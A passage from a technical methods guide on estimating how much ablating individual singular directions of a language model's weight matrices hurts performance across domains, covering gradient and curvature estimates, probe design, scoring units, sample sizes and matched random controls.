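### The first-order estimate

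Let ℓ be the average log-likelihood per token on a probe set. Its gradient with respect to W is a matrix G of the same shape, whose entries give the rate at which ℓ rises as each weight increases. For a small change ΔW,

change in ℓ ≈ Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ

Ablation makes ΔW = −σₖuₖvₖᵀ, so ℓ changes by about −σₖuₖᵀGvₖ. Damage is the log-likelihood before ablation minus the log-likelihood after it, so the sign flips:

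D(k, d) ≈ σₖ uₖᵀ G vₖ

If strengthening a direction would raise the log-likelihood, then uₖᵀGvₖ is positive, and removing the direction should do positive damage. Compression papers usually take the gradient of the loss, −ℓ, so their formula has a minus sign.

G is also an average over tokens, which shows what the estimate measures. If xₜ is the matrix's input at token t, and gₜ is the gradient of the total log-likelihood with respect to its output there, then

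σₖ uₖᵀ G vₖ = (1/N) Σₜ (σₖ vₖ · xₜ)(uₖ · gₜ)

The first bracket is how much of uₖ the direction contributes at that token, and the second is how much the log-likelihood would rise with a little more uₖ. A direction scores highly when it contributes a lot at tokens where the predictions are sensitive to uₖ. Positive and negative products can cancel across tokens, so a direction with an average near zero may still affect individual tokens.

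One backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, gives G for every matrix in the model. A few matrix multiplications then give the derivatives for all the singular directions, which are the diagonal entries of UᵀGV. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so five probe sets that take 30 seconds to score would take about 90 seconds to score and differentiate, compared with 250 days for a full exact sweep.

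For a head's value-output product, the removed part is uuᵀW_O, where W_O is the head's slice of the output matrix. The corresponding estimate is uᵀG_O W_Oᵀu, where G_O is the gradient for that slice. If the map folds normalization weights into a matrix, the researcher should fold them in before taking the gradient, so that the gradient and the singular vectors are computed for the same matrix.

### A worked example

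The matrix W = diag(3, 1) has two singular directions. For a single token with input x = (0.1, 2), the output is Wx = (0.3, 2). Suppose the gradient of the loss at that output is (−0.5, −0.1), so a small increase in either output coordinate would improve the prediction.

The gradient of the log-likelihood at the output is (0.5, 0.1). Multiplying each of its entries by each entry of the input gives

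G = [0.05, 1.0; 0.01, 0.2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both singular vectors of the first direction are (1, 0), so uᵀGv picks out the top-left entry, and the estimated damage is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 nats. For the second direction it is 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 nats.

Removing the weaker direction therefore does more damage, so ranking by σ puts the two in the wrong order. The first direction is three times as strong, but the input contains so little of its pattern that it contributes only 0.3 to the output, against 2 for the second. The prediction is five times as sensitive to the first direction's output, but this only partly offsets its smaller contribution.

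Such misordering can substantially increase a real model's loss. In Xu's experiments, dropping the weakest 20% of the unembedding's directions instead of a random 20% increased the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats, depending on the model.

### Curvature

The first-order estimate assumes that damage grows in a straight line as σₖ falls to zero. Adding a second-order term gives

D(k, d) ≈ σₖ uₖᵀ G vₖ − ½σₖ²hₖ

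where hₖ is the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to σₖ. If hₖ is negative, each further reduction in σₖ costs more than the last, and the first-order estimate is too low. In the unembedding hₖ is never positive, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the logits and the logits depend linearly on the unembedding. The first-order estimate can't overstate the damage there.

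Curvature can reverse the ranking in the worked example. Suppose the second derivative of the loss is 4 along the first output and 0.02 along the second. Removing the first direction changes the output by 0.3, which adds ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 nats. Removing the second changes it by 2, which adds ½ × 0.02 × 2² = 0.04. The totals are now 0.33 and 0.24, so removing the first direction raises the loss more.

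When a model has converged, the average gradient over its training data is close to zero, so every direction's first-order score on that data is also close to zero, however much the model depends on that direction. Scores for individual domains can be nonzero, but they must roughly cancel when weighted by each domain's share of the training data. A map made from gradients alone would then show which domains would gain and which would lose from slightly weakening a direction. That could look like specificity even if removing the direction entirely would hurt every domain. Real models rarely converge completely and are often trained further on other data, so the cancellation is only approximate.

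Asante, Chang and Li (2026), in *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, use the second-order formula to choose which singular directions to drop. They show that the remaining error is at most (ρ/6)σₖ³, where ρ limits how quickly the curvature can change. To estimate the curvature of many directions at once, they nudge every singular value up or down by a small ε/2, choosing the signs at random, and compute the gradient. They then reverse all the signs and compute it again. The difference between the two gradients for direction k, multiplied by its sign and divided by ε, estimates the second derivative of the loss. The other directions also affect this difference, but their effects cancel on average because the signs are random. To save computation, they apply the procedure only to a pool of candidates. When they compressed Llama 2 7B for two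 sets of mathematics problems, choosing directions by the gradient alone consistently gave worse results than including curvature.

Curvature also explains why the damage from a group need not equal the sum of its members' damage. The second-order term for a group contains every pair of directions:

−½ Σₖ Σⱼ σₖσⱼhₖⱼ

The entries with k = j are the individual curvatures, and the rest describe interactions between pairs of directions. A group of 410 directions has 410 individual curvatures and 83,845 interacting pairs. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) derives the same pairwise form for compression, and its model of the loss omits the first-order term.

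Deng and colleagues observed such an interaction in Gemma 2 2B, although they removed residual-stream directions. In some layers, removing the top two French directions together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. The loss on Spanish and Japanese rose by about the sum.

### Where gradient estimates fail

The most detailed tests of gradient estimates come from activation patching, a method that replaces a component's output on one text with its output on another and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates that effect with gradients. Ablating a singular direction is similar because it changes a matrix's output by a known amount. However, the tests cover attention heads, neurons and the connections between components, so the measured error rates may not apply to singular directions.

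*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early test, compares estimated and exact effects for connections between components and finds a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For one badly overestimated connection, most of the effect appeared early in the change and then levelled off, but the estimate extended the steep initial gradient in a straight line.

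In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they measured the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of exact effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, this error was about 20% on naming who received an object and on comparing numbers, and 53% on recalling facts. A second-order correction lowered the first two errors to about 8%, but the third only to 51%.

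In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An experimenter who tested only the top twenty by that estimate would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to distrust by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.18/0.15 = 1.2 for the first direction and 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 for the second. On Pythia 410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but about two-thirds of the flagged estimates were acceptable. The curvature has to include how the rest of the network responds. Correcting with only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

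There is little reason to compute this second-order correction one direction at a time for a fragility map, because each direction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while exact ablation takes one forward pass. The correction saves time only when one calculation covers many directions, as in Asante and colleagues' random nudges.

Gradient estimates for queries and keys need particular care, because the softmax that turns relevance scores into attention weights flattens out when one token already receives nearly all the attention. If a token has an attention weight of 0.999, the gradient predicts that lowering its score by one unit reduces the weight by about 0.001. For a fall of 7 units it predicts a reduction of 0.007, but the weight actually falls by about 0.52, to 0.48, so the estimate is about 75 times too small.

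*AtP* (2024) reports many effects missed in this way, especially among queries and keys. It greatly reduced their number by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the change and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. To apply this method to a query or key direction, the experimenter can remove the direction, recalculate the attention weights of the affected heads, and multiply each change in weight by the gradient with respect to that weight.

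The problem also occurs when an attention weight starts small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A gradient taken at the starting point does not capture this later increase.

### Gradient scores in published methods

Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, use first-order scores to compress models. They calculate the scores from 256 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each 2,048 tokens long. They decompose the activation-weighted matrix WS, with those passages as the calibration text, so the gradient needs a matching adjustment. If G_L is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient with respect to WS is H = G_L S⁻ᵀ, and the predicted change in loss from removing component i is

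ΔLᵢ ≈ −σᵢuᵢᵀHvᵢ

This is the first-order damage formula in terms of the loss. But σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and vectors of WS, so the part removed from W is σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀS⁻¹, which usually isn't a singular direction of W. These scores can be used in a map only if its rows use the same weighting. *IO-SVD* (2026) derives a similar score that also weights the output side, and ranks components by the score's absolute value.

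Abbasi and colleagues use the sign too. Within each matrix, they remove components from weakest to strongest. At each step they choose among the matrices so that predicted increases and decreases in loss balance, keeping the running total near zero. They compared this rule with several others on LLaMA-7B, whose perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.68 when intact:

| Rule for choosing what to remove | Perplexity, 60% of weights kept | Perplexity, 40% kept |
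|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted improvement | 373,585 | 160,594 |
| Smallest singular value | 32,750 | 803,599 |
| Smallest absolute predicted change | 88.7 | 341.3 |
| The same, weakest first within each matrix | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Balanced predictions, weakest first | 11.4 | 45.2 |

The first row is the most useful for a fragility map. Deleting the components predicted to hurt the model raised its perplexity far above 32,000, the value for guessing uniformly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens. Perplexity would have fallen if the predictions held for large removals. Negative first-order scores are therefore poor evidence that a set of directions is harmful. Removing components with small scores was much safer, especially when the components were also weak. This is probably because, with activation weighting, σᵢ measures the size of a component's contribution, and the curvature term omitted from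 the first-order estimate grows with the square of that size.

Abbasi and colleagues also tried diagonal Fisher information, which approximates curvature from squared gradients. With 40% of the weights removed, this method gave a perplexity of 11.98, slightly worse than the 11.44 from first-order scores. This result doesn't contradict that of Asante and colleagues, who estimated the second derivative itself. Both studies judge their scores by how well the compressed model performs, after thousands of interacting removals, and neither compares the predicted damage from removing an individual direction with the exact damage.

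Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, come closer to such a check. They wanted a faster version of LASER, which deletes the weaker directions of one matrix at a time and keeps the deletion that most improves accuracy on a task. Their method computes the gradient G on 100 examples, then uᵢᵀGvᵢ for every direction. For each matrix, it adds up the negative values among the twenty directions with the smallest singular values. It then deletes directions from the five matrices with the most negative totals and tests the resulting accuracy.

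In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, LASER searched 56 matrices. Sreeram and colleagues first tested their shortcut with gradients from the same examples that LASER used. Testing only the five matrices that the shortcut ranked highest gave at least the same accuracy as the full search on five of eight datasets, with about a tenth of the computation. On a sixth, accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower. But when the task was to infer a person's gender from a short biography, the full search reached 97.5% and the shortcut only 81.0%. The shortcut usually found a good matrix but sometimes missed a much better one. These results concern the ranking of matrices for a task, so they are weak evidence of how accurate any single direction's score is.

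The sign of the score in *Compress to Impress* needs checking before anyone reuses the method. Sreeram and colleagues treat a large negative score as a reason to remove a direction. That is correct if G is the gradient of the log-likelihood, but they define G as the gradient of the loss. Under that definition, a negative score would mean that reducing σᵢ raises the loss, which is how Abbasi and colleagues interpret it. The score also leaves out the factor σᵢ, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in σᵢ and does not estimate the effect of removing the direction completely.

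Two of their side experiments are useful for planning a sweep. In four GPT-J matrices, the rank correlation between singular values and these gradients was between 0.006 and 0.035, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other. Reducing the sample from 100 examples to 80 moved the best matrix for the gender task from the top five to sixth place, so a strict cutoff on a small sample can discard good candidates by chance.

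### A workable order

The first step is to compute the first-order score of every direction in every domain, using the attention correction for queries and keys. A direction should become a candidate if its score is large in any domain, whether positive or negative. Ranking by the average over domains would miss directions whose positive and negative scores cancel. Ranking separately within each type of matrix also helps keep systematic underestimates in one type from excluding its directions.

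The next step is to ablate each tenth of every matrix's spectrum and measure the loss directly, because the gradient may give a low score to every direction in an important group. If ablating a group raises the loss by much more than the sum of its members' scores, the experimenter should split the group and test the parts.

Gradients can help split a group's damage among its directions if they are taken halfway through the removal. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that such gradients give estimates close to the exact effect of an intervention. To get them, we run the model with all the group's directions at half strength and compute each σₖuₖᵀGvₖ there, using the full σₖ. If the damage is quadratic in the directions' shared strength, these scores add up exactly to the group's damage. Each score includes part of the interactions between directions, so it isn't the damage from removing that direction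 alone.

The last step is to ablate the best candidates one at a time, along with a random sample of the directions that neither earlier step selected. At 30 seconds each, two thousand candidates and a thousand others would take 25 hours. Using different texts from the screen's prevents directions that scored highly by chance from keeping their inflated scores.

The random sample can only put an upper limit on how much the screen has missed. If none of the thousand directions does noticeable damage, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest do. In a model with 720,000 directions, the screen could still have missed about 2,000. The sample can also improve the estimates. Zhang and Wang's Guided-AP method learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements and uses them to correct the other estimates. The same idea could work here, with a separate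 correction for each matrix type, but the finished map should still mark which cells are exact ablations and which are estimates.

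## Building the domain probes and scoring log-likelihood

Exact ablations and gradient estimates both depend on the probe set, because removing a direction only hurts the model's predictions on text where the model uses it. A mathematics probe built from word problems will mostly measure how well the model predicts English, unless the experimenter scores only the tokens that require mathematics. Building a probe means choosing the texts, the tokens to score within them, and a unit that makes the results comparable.

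### Scoring a fixed text

The experimenter writes a prompt and a target for each probe item in advance, and scores only the target. At each position in the target, the model receives the prompt and the preceding target tokens, and the experimenter records the probability it assigns to the actual next token. A single forward pass produces these probabilities for the whole target. The intact and ablated models receive the same text, so any difference between their scores comes from the ablation.

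Generated text doesn't allow such a direct comparison. If the ablated model starts its answer with "First" and the intact model starts with "We", they continue from different texts and their later tokens no longer correspond. The result also depends on the sampling method and on the program that extracts the final answer.

Scoring fixed text hides errors that build up, because the ablated model receives the correct earlier steps even if it would have got the first one wrong. Suppose ablation lowers the chance that the model's top choice is correct from 99.5% to 98% per token. If a solution has 100 tokens that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless solution falls from 61% to 13%.

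The average excludes prompt tokens because most of them are ordinary prose. If ablating a direction lowers the log-likelihood by 0.10 nats on each of 20 target tokens and has no effect on 80 prompt tokens, averaging over all 100 gives a drop of only 0.02 nats. Including the prompt can also make a direction that merely helps predict English show damage in the mathematics, reasoning and factual columns, because all three have English prompts. Damage on prompt tokens is worth storing in a separate column as a check. The ablation still applies while the model processes the prompt, so damage on the target includes any harm from processing the question badly.

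### An item for each domain

| Domain | Prompt | Scored target |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A box holds 14 pens. Three boxes hold 14 × 3 = | 42 |
| Code | A function's name, arguments and description | The function body |
| Reasoning | Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. The shortest is | Carl |
| Factual recall | The capital of France is | Paris |
| Languages | None | A whole sentence, with translations |

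In mathematics, a reasonable compromise is to include the worked solution but score only the numbers that come straight after an equals sign. Scoring the whole solution would include a lot of prose and punctuation. If only the final answer is scored and it follows the full solution, it is usually a copy of the last number, and the model may still be able to copy a number it could no longer calculate. If the answer directly follows the question, the model has to do the whole calculation without writing any steps, which many intact models can't do for longer problems.

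Many different function bodies would be correct, but the probe scores only one. Comments and variable names are largely a matter of taste, while indentation and closing brackets are so predictable that they dilute the average. Removing the comments helps. Token-by-token scores then show whether the ablation makes the model worse at predicting the logic or the layout.

Reasoning items should have conclusions that the model can't recall from its training data or guess from the wording. In the example above, a model that repeated the last name would be right. Half the items should therefore reverse the premises ("Ben is taller than Carl. Anna is taller than Ben."), so that the answer stays the same but is no longer the last name mentioned.

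For factual recall, the target is the object of the fact, including all its tokens if the name has several. The intact model should give the object a high probability, since a drop from one in ten thousand to one in twenty thousand is hardly a loss of knowledge. But even a random change to the weights will tend to look harmful on items selected this way, because probabilities that happen to be high have further to fall. A matched control therefore has to use the same items.

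A shift toward formatting tokens can also look like lost knowledge. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow users' requests) whose top prediction for a factual prompt was "Paris" at 20.2%. Under 8 of 24 perturbations, the top prediction changed to a formatting token such as a colon or a pair of asterisks. The model may still have retained the fact in those cases. An experimenter can check for this by looking at which tokens gained the probability that the right answer lost.

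In the language columns, every token of the sentence counts toward the score because the probe tests the language itself. FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages, keeps the content the same across columns. Whole sentences are better than word lists here because isolated words would miss the effect of context. Deng and colleagues put nouns from one language at the end of sentences in another and found that a Spanish opening made the model's Spanish directions more active on French and Korean nouns, and its French and Korean directions less active.

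### Different starting losses and lengths

A rise of 0.15 nats per token multiplies perplexity by e^0.15, or about 1.16. The rise in perplexity points depends on the starting value, and real data show how much this can matter. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports perplexities for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the removal of at least seven of its 32 layers. The last two columns here follow from those figures:

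| Text | Intact perplexity | After removal | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 6.24 | 14.74 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| C4 (web pages) | 8.37 | 16.72 | 8.35 | 0.69 |
| LAMBADA (novels) | 16.21 | 31.60 | 15.39 | 0.67 |

Judged by the rise in perplexity, the novels suffered by far the most. In nats they suffered the least.

Equal drops in log-likelihood can have unequal consequences. Reducing the correct token's probability from 0.99 to 0.85 lowers log-likelihood by about 0.15 nats, and so does reducing it from 0.05 to 0.043. If the model samples its next token, the first change raises its error rate from 1% to 15%, while the second raises it only from 95% to 95.7%. Rescaling whole columns of the map can partly account for this, but the cells in each column must first share a unit.

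Unequal target lengths within a domain also affect the result. Suppose one target has 4 tokens and loses 0.5 nats on each, while another has 96 tokens and loses 0.02 on each. Pooling all 100 tokens, as the definition of damage does, gives 0.039, while averaging the two items equally gives 0.26. Pooling measures how much the model loses on a typical token, whereas equal weighting measures how much it loses on a typical problem. The two agree when all targets have the same length, so it is simplest to choose targets of similar length. Where that isn't possible, the map should include a note of which average was used.

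### Tokenizers and bytes

Ablation doesn't change the tokenizer, so the intact and ablated versions of one model always split a text into the same tokens. Tokenization becomes a problem when an experimenter compares maps of two models with different tokenizers. Llama 3.1, for example, usually treats a three-digit number as one token, while Qwen2.5 splits it into three. The same total drop in that number's log-likelihood would look three times as large per token in Llama.

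For text in one language, dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives the two models a common unit. Many papers report bits per byte, and *Parameter Golf* (2026) gives the conversion from nats per token. Applied to damage, it is

damage in bits per byte = damage in nats per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In that paper's examples, tokens average about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 and about 3.7 bytes with a vocabulary of 8,192. Damage of 0.15 nats per token therefore equals 0.090 bits per byte for the smaller vocabulary and 0.058 for the larger.

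The byte count must cover exactly the text that contributes to the score. *TokEval* (2026) warns about mismatches in documents cut off at the model's length limit. Dividing the loss on the part that fits by the bytes of the whole document makes the model look better than it is. The same mistake is easy to make in a fragility map, by scoring only a function body but dividing by the bytes of the whole file.

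Bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer, though researchers often describe it as tokenizer-independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists that belief as a myth. The tokenizer influences what each model learns in training, and scoring in a common unit doesn't undo that, so some of the difference between two models' maps may still come from their tokenizers.

### Comparing languages

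Bytes are a poor unit for comparing damage across languages, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) measures this effect with 50 small GPT-2 models that differ only in language and vocabulary size. The training texts were translations of each other in ten languages. Loss per byte was lower for languages whose text took more bytes, with a rank correlation of −0.94, and loss per token fell almost as consistently with the number of tokens (−0.93). The total loss on a sentence had no significant correlation with the sentence's length in bytes, characters or tokens.

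The same distortions appeared in BLOOM, a large multilingual model. BLOOM was trained on very little Russian, but Russian scored best of four languages on loss per token because the tokenizer broke it into many small, predictable pieces. Chinese scored worst on loss per byte, although it had the second-largest share of the training data. Only total loss per sentence ranked the languages in the order expected from their training data.

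These tests compared the losses of intact models, but dividing ablation damage by tokens or bytes introduces the same distortion. Suppose ablating a direction lowers the log-likelihood of a French sentence and its Thai translation by 3 nats each. If the French sentence has 30 tokens and 130 bytes, and the Thai one has 60 tokens and 300 bytes, the damage is 0.10 nats per token in French and 0.05 in Thai, or 0.033 and 0.014 bits per byte. In either unit, the model would appear to depend more on the direction for French, even though the total damage is the same for the same content.

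Language columns should therefore also include the total damage per parallel sentence, and comparisons between languages should use that figure. Similarly, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte to compare tokenizers within a language and adds bits per sentence for comparisons between languages.

The comparison may depend on which translation is used, because a sentence has many possible translations and some are more predictable than others. *Apples to Apples?* tests this with two independent German translations of the same English text. English had a lower total loss than either translation, and than sets made by always taking the more predictable or the less predictable German version of each sentence. The ranking of the two languages was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. A language probe could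 therefore start with about 500 sentences, although differences in damage may be smaller than differences in loss and so need more. The method also assumes that translations carry about the same amount of information in every language, which linguists dispute.

### Log-likelihood, margins and generated answers

Log-likelihood is more sensitive than benchmark scores, sometimes much more. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well benchmarks separate models with about a billion parameters. They divided the spread of scores among 25 such models by the amount a model's score fluctuated over its last few training checkpoints. Replacing each benchmark's usual score with the log-likelihood per byte of the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (short Python exercises) and from 1.9 to 88.6 on a set of harder mathematics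 problems. Models of this size rarely solve such problems, so their accuracy differs little. The study compared different models and did not ablate any, so the gain may differ in an ablation experiment.

A second measure is the margin, the log-likelihood of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. *TokEval* describes tests of grammar that work this way, in which the model passes if it gives a correct sentence a higher total log-likelihood than a nearly identical incorrect one. The two answers should have the same number of tokens, because a longer answer usually has a lower total. The margin ignores any loss that affects both answers equally, which is sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. In this invented example, a model answers a question with a single token:

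| Condition | Probability of right answer | Probability of best wrong answer | Most likely token | Damage (nats) | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.15 | Right answer | | 1.39 |
| Answer weakened | 0.45 | 0.30 | Right answer | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Answer lost | 0.20 | 0.55 | Wrong answer | 1.10 | −1.01 |
| Format lost | 0.06 | 0.015 | Formatting symbol | 2.30 | 1.39 |

When the ablation only weakens the answer, both likelihood measures change but the generated answer stays correct. When it disrupts the format, the margin doesn't change. The model would still be correct on a multiple-choice test that compares the likelihoods of the options, but it would begin a written answer with a formatting symbol.

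Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment that Badkur and Dak describe in the abstract of a 2026 preprint. They added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. With strong noise in the attention matrices of layer 29, the model retained 47.4% of its performance when they compared the likelihoods of the options. When it had to generate an answer, it retained only 4.4%, and in 93.1% of cases they could not extract an answer from its output. Their results had at first seemed to show that different capabilities depend on different components, but testing the same questions both ways showed that the scoring method mattered more. They conclude that one cannot use log-likelihood to certify that a modified model can generate answers.

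The conclusion is sound, but 47.4% probably exaggerates how much knowledge survived. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the intact model gets two-thirds right, guessing would count as retaining 37.5% of its performance, and retaining 47.4% means getting about 32% right. The noise would then have removed most of the model's accuracy above guessing, and the generated score fell further mainly because most responses contained no usable answer. Comparing options is also closer to measuring the margin than the damage. Measuring damage might have revealed the problem, because the right answer usually loses probability when the model becomes much more likely to write something else.

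Under weaker noise, the model retained 82.2% of its performance on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, but only 45.1% on GSM8K. Refusals of unsafe requests varied much more between random draws of the noise than the capability scores did, with a standard deviation of 67.6% of the mean compared with under 13%. A map with a refusal column would therefore need many more random draws for its controls.

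Studies that remove whole parts of a model have found a similar gap between choosing an answer and writing one. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), earlier work kept more than 80% of a model's accuracy after removing 20 to 25% of its layers, but the result did not consistently extend to tasks such as GSM8K. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the softmax, which turns modest changes in the logits into large changes in probability. If a wrong token's logit rises by 2 relative to the right token's, the odds in its favour rise more than sevenfold. When the model generates text, a wrong token also becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so its effects aren't limited to one position as they are with fixed text.

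Damage is still the practical measure for a full sweep, because generating answers for hundreds of thousands of directions would take far too long. For items with a natural wrong answer, the experimenter can also compute the margin with little extra computation. Before claiming that a direction supports the ability to solve problems, however, the experimenter should have the ablated model generate answers and count responses with no recognizable answer separately from wrong ones.

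### How many items

The difference between the intact and ablated scores on each item gives a standard error for the damage. If these paired differences have a standard deviation s over n independent items, then

standard error = s / √n

With 200 items and s = 0.4 nats, the standard error is 0.4/√200, or about 0.028 nats, so a 95% interval extends about 0.055 nats either side of the estimate. Damage of 0.15 nats would be clear, 0.06 would be barely distinguishable from zero, and 0.01 would be undetectable. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 nats would take 6,400 items.

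Pairing matters because some items are much harder than others. Suppose the log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats across items, both before and after ablation, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.875. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.8² × (1 − 0.875)) = 0.4 nats. Scoring the intact and ablated models on different sets of 200 items would give a standard error of 0.08 nats for the mean difference, and matching the paired design would take eight times as many items. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which examines changes to a model's input, also calls for measures of uncertainty on paired differences from the baseline.

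A standard deviation of 0.4 is large for a single direction, since most directions change most items very little. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the same 200 items give a standard error of 0.0014. The standard deviation differs between directions and domains, so each pair of direction and domain needs its own standard error. An experimenter can estimate typical standard deviations from a pilot run of a few dozen directions before choosing the number of items.

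The independent units are items, not tokens, because damage at one token tends to resemble damage at other tokens in the same solution. With 50 tokens per item and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, treating every token as independent would make the standard error about 2.4 times too small. If items differ in length and the map pools their tokens, resampling whole items at random and recalculating the damage each time gives a suitable standard error.

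Accuracy needs large samples too. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) uses 30 questions from each MMLU subject, 1,710 in total, and puts the noise at about 1.2 percentage points. That is the expected standard error if the model gets about half of the questions right, and few single directions are likely to change accuracy by that much. Even with log-likelihood, thousands of harmless directions in a full sweep would exceed two standard errors by chance, so the threshold also has to account for the number of tests.

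Adding items helps only if they are good. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's subjects separated models more reliably than the full set. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 least reliable subjects. Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in a fragility map. If ablation weakens the model's knowledge of the true answer, the incorrect answer in the key may become more likely, and the measured damage for that item will be negative.

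### Contamination, duplicates and separate sets

If a probe item was in the model's training data, the model may have memorized it. Removing a direction could then lower the mathematics score by disrupting a memorized solution, even if the model can still calculate as well as before. Items from public benchmarks carry the greatest risk of this. Changing the numbers in each problem and recalculating the solution tests for memorization. If the damage largely disappears on the altered problems, the direction probably supports recall of the originals. Facts can't be altered this way, but rewording the prompt at least separates knowledge of the fact from memory of a particular sentence.

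Near-duplicates make a probe seem larger than it is. If 200 items are 50 problems in four almost identical versions each, the effective number of items is close to 50. With s = 0.4, the standard error is then about 0.057, twice the value for 200 independent items. Duplicates in different domains may also show similar damage simply because they share content, as with a word problem in the mathematics set and a program in the code set that solves it.

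Choosing and testing directions on the same items can greatly inflate their measured damage. Suppose none of Llama 3.1 8B's 720,000 directions did any real damage and every measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.028 nats. The largest result would still be about 0.14 nats, because it would be the most extreme of 720,000 random errors. On new items, the same direction would average zero. Before the sweep begins, the experimenter should fix one set of items for choosing directions and another for testing them.

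A random split can separate related items, so all versions of a problem should go into the same set, and so should all translations of a sentence. FLORES often takes neighbouring sentences from one article, so it is safer to split it by article. Deng and colleagues chose their language-specific directions using the first 100 sentences of a ten-language subset of FLORES. Anyone adapting their method to a fragility map should measure the damage on later sentences, starting with a new article.

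## Testing damage against matched controls

The damage from ablating a direction can recur on new items and still reveal little about that direction, because any large enough change to the weights makes a model worse. The experimenter therefore needs matched controls, which are changes of the same size and rank to the same matrix, in randomly chosen directions. In the invented map, ablating direction B lowered log-likelihood in mathematics by 0.062 nats per token. If the controls lower it by 0.004 nats on average, the model depends on B in particular, but if they lower it by 0.058, ablating B does about as much damage as any change of that size.

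This check matters most for the strongest directions. In the layers that Shihab and colleagues edited, the strongest 1% of active directions (those that count toward the numerical rank) held between 31% and 41% of the total squared strength, depending on the model. The weakest 1% held at most 0.071%. A ranking by raw damage would therefore place the strongest directions higher even if the model were equally sensitive to changes in every direction.

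Size probably doesn't fully explain the damage. In an experiment in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), every perturbation had the same total size, but those along the dominant singular directions still did the most harm. However, the experiment grouped directions by their share of the squared strength, so the top group presumably concentrated the same change in fewer directions. A good control also has to match how concentrated the change is.

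### What each control holds equal

| Control | What it matches | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of directions removed | Removing this many directions always hurts |
| Equal removed energy | Sum of the squared entries of the change | The damage depends only on the total size of the change |
| Equal perturbation spectrum | Every singular value of the change | The damage comes from a strong change along a few directions |
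| Equal activation size | Size of the effect on real text | The damage comes from disturbing the activations this much |
| Weakest active directions | Number of directions, from the same matrix | Removing any learned directions hurts |

Ablating an equal number of random directions is a poor control for ablating the strongest ones. A random 1% of a matrix's directions holds about 1% of its squared strength on average, while the strongest 1% holds 37.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

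Two changes to a matrix can have equal energy (the sum of their squared singular values) but differ in how concentrated they are. Removing one direction of strength 10 gives a change with an energy of 100, and so does removing 100 directions of strength 1. For an input that lies entirely along one removed direction, the first change alters the output ten times as much as the second. Matching the perturbation spectrum, which is the list of the change's singular values, removes this difference.

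Two changes with the same spectrum can still have very different effects on real text, because activations vary more along some directions than others. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that, in five sets of activations, a direction fitted to predict a score carried 1.63 to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions carried 0.049 to 0.259% on average. The fitted direction carried at least six times as much variance as the average random one. Singular directions that line up with the inputs will also carry more variance than random ones, although the fitted direction was not itself a singular direction.

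This advantage can create a false finding. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) re-examined an earlier finding that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The original random directions were too weak a control. When they drew new random directions that varied in the same way as real activations, most of the gap disappeared, although the result differed between layers.

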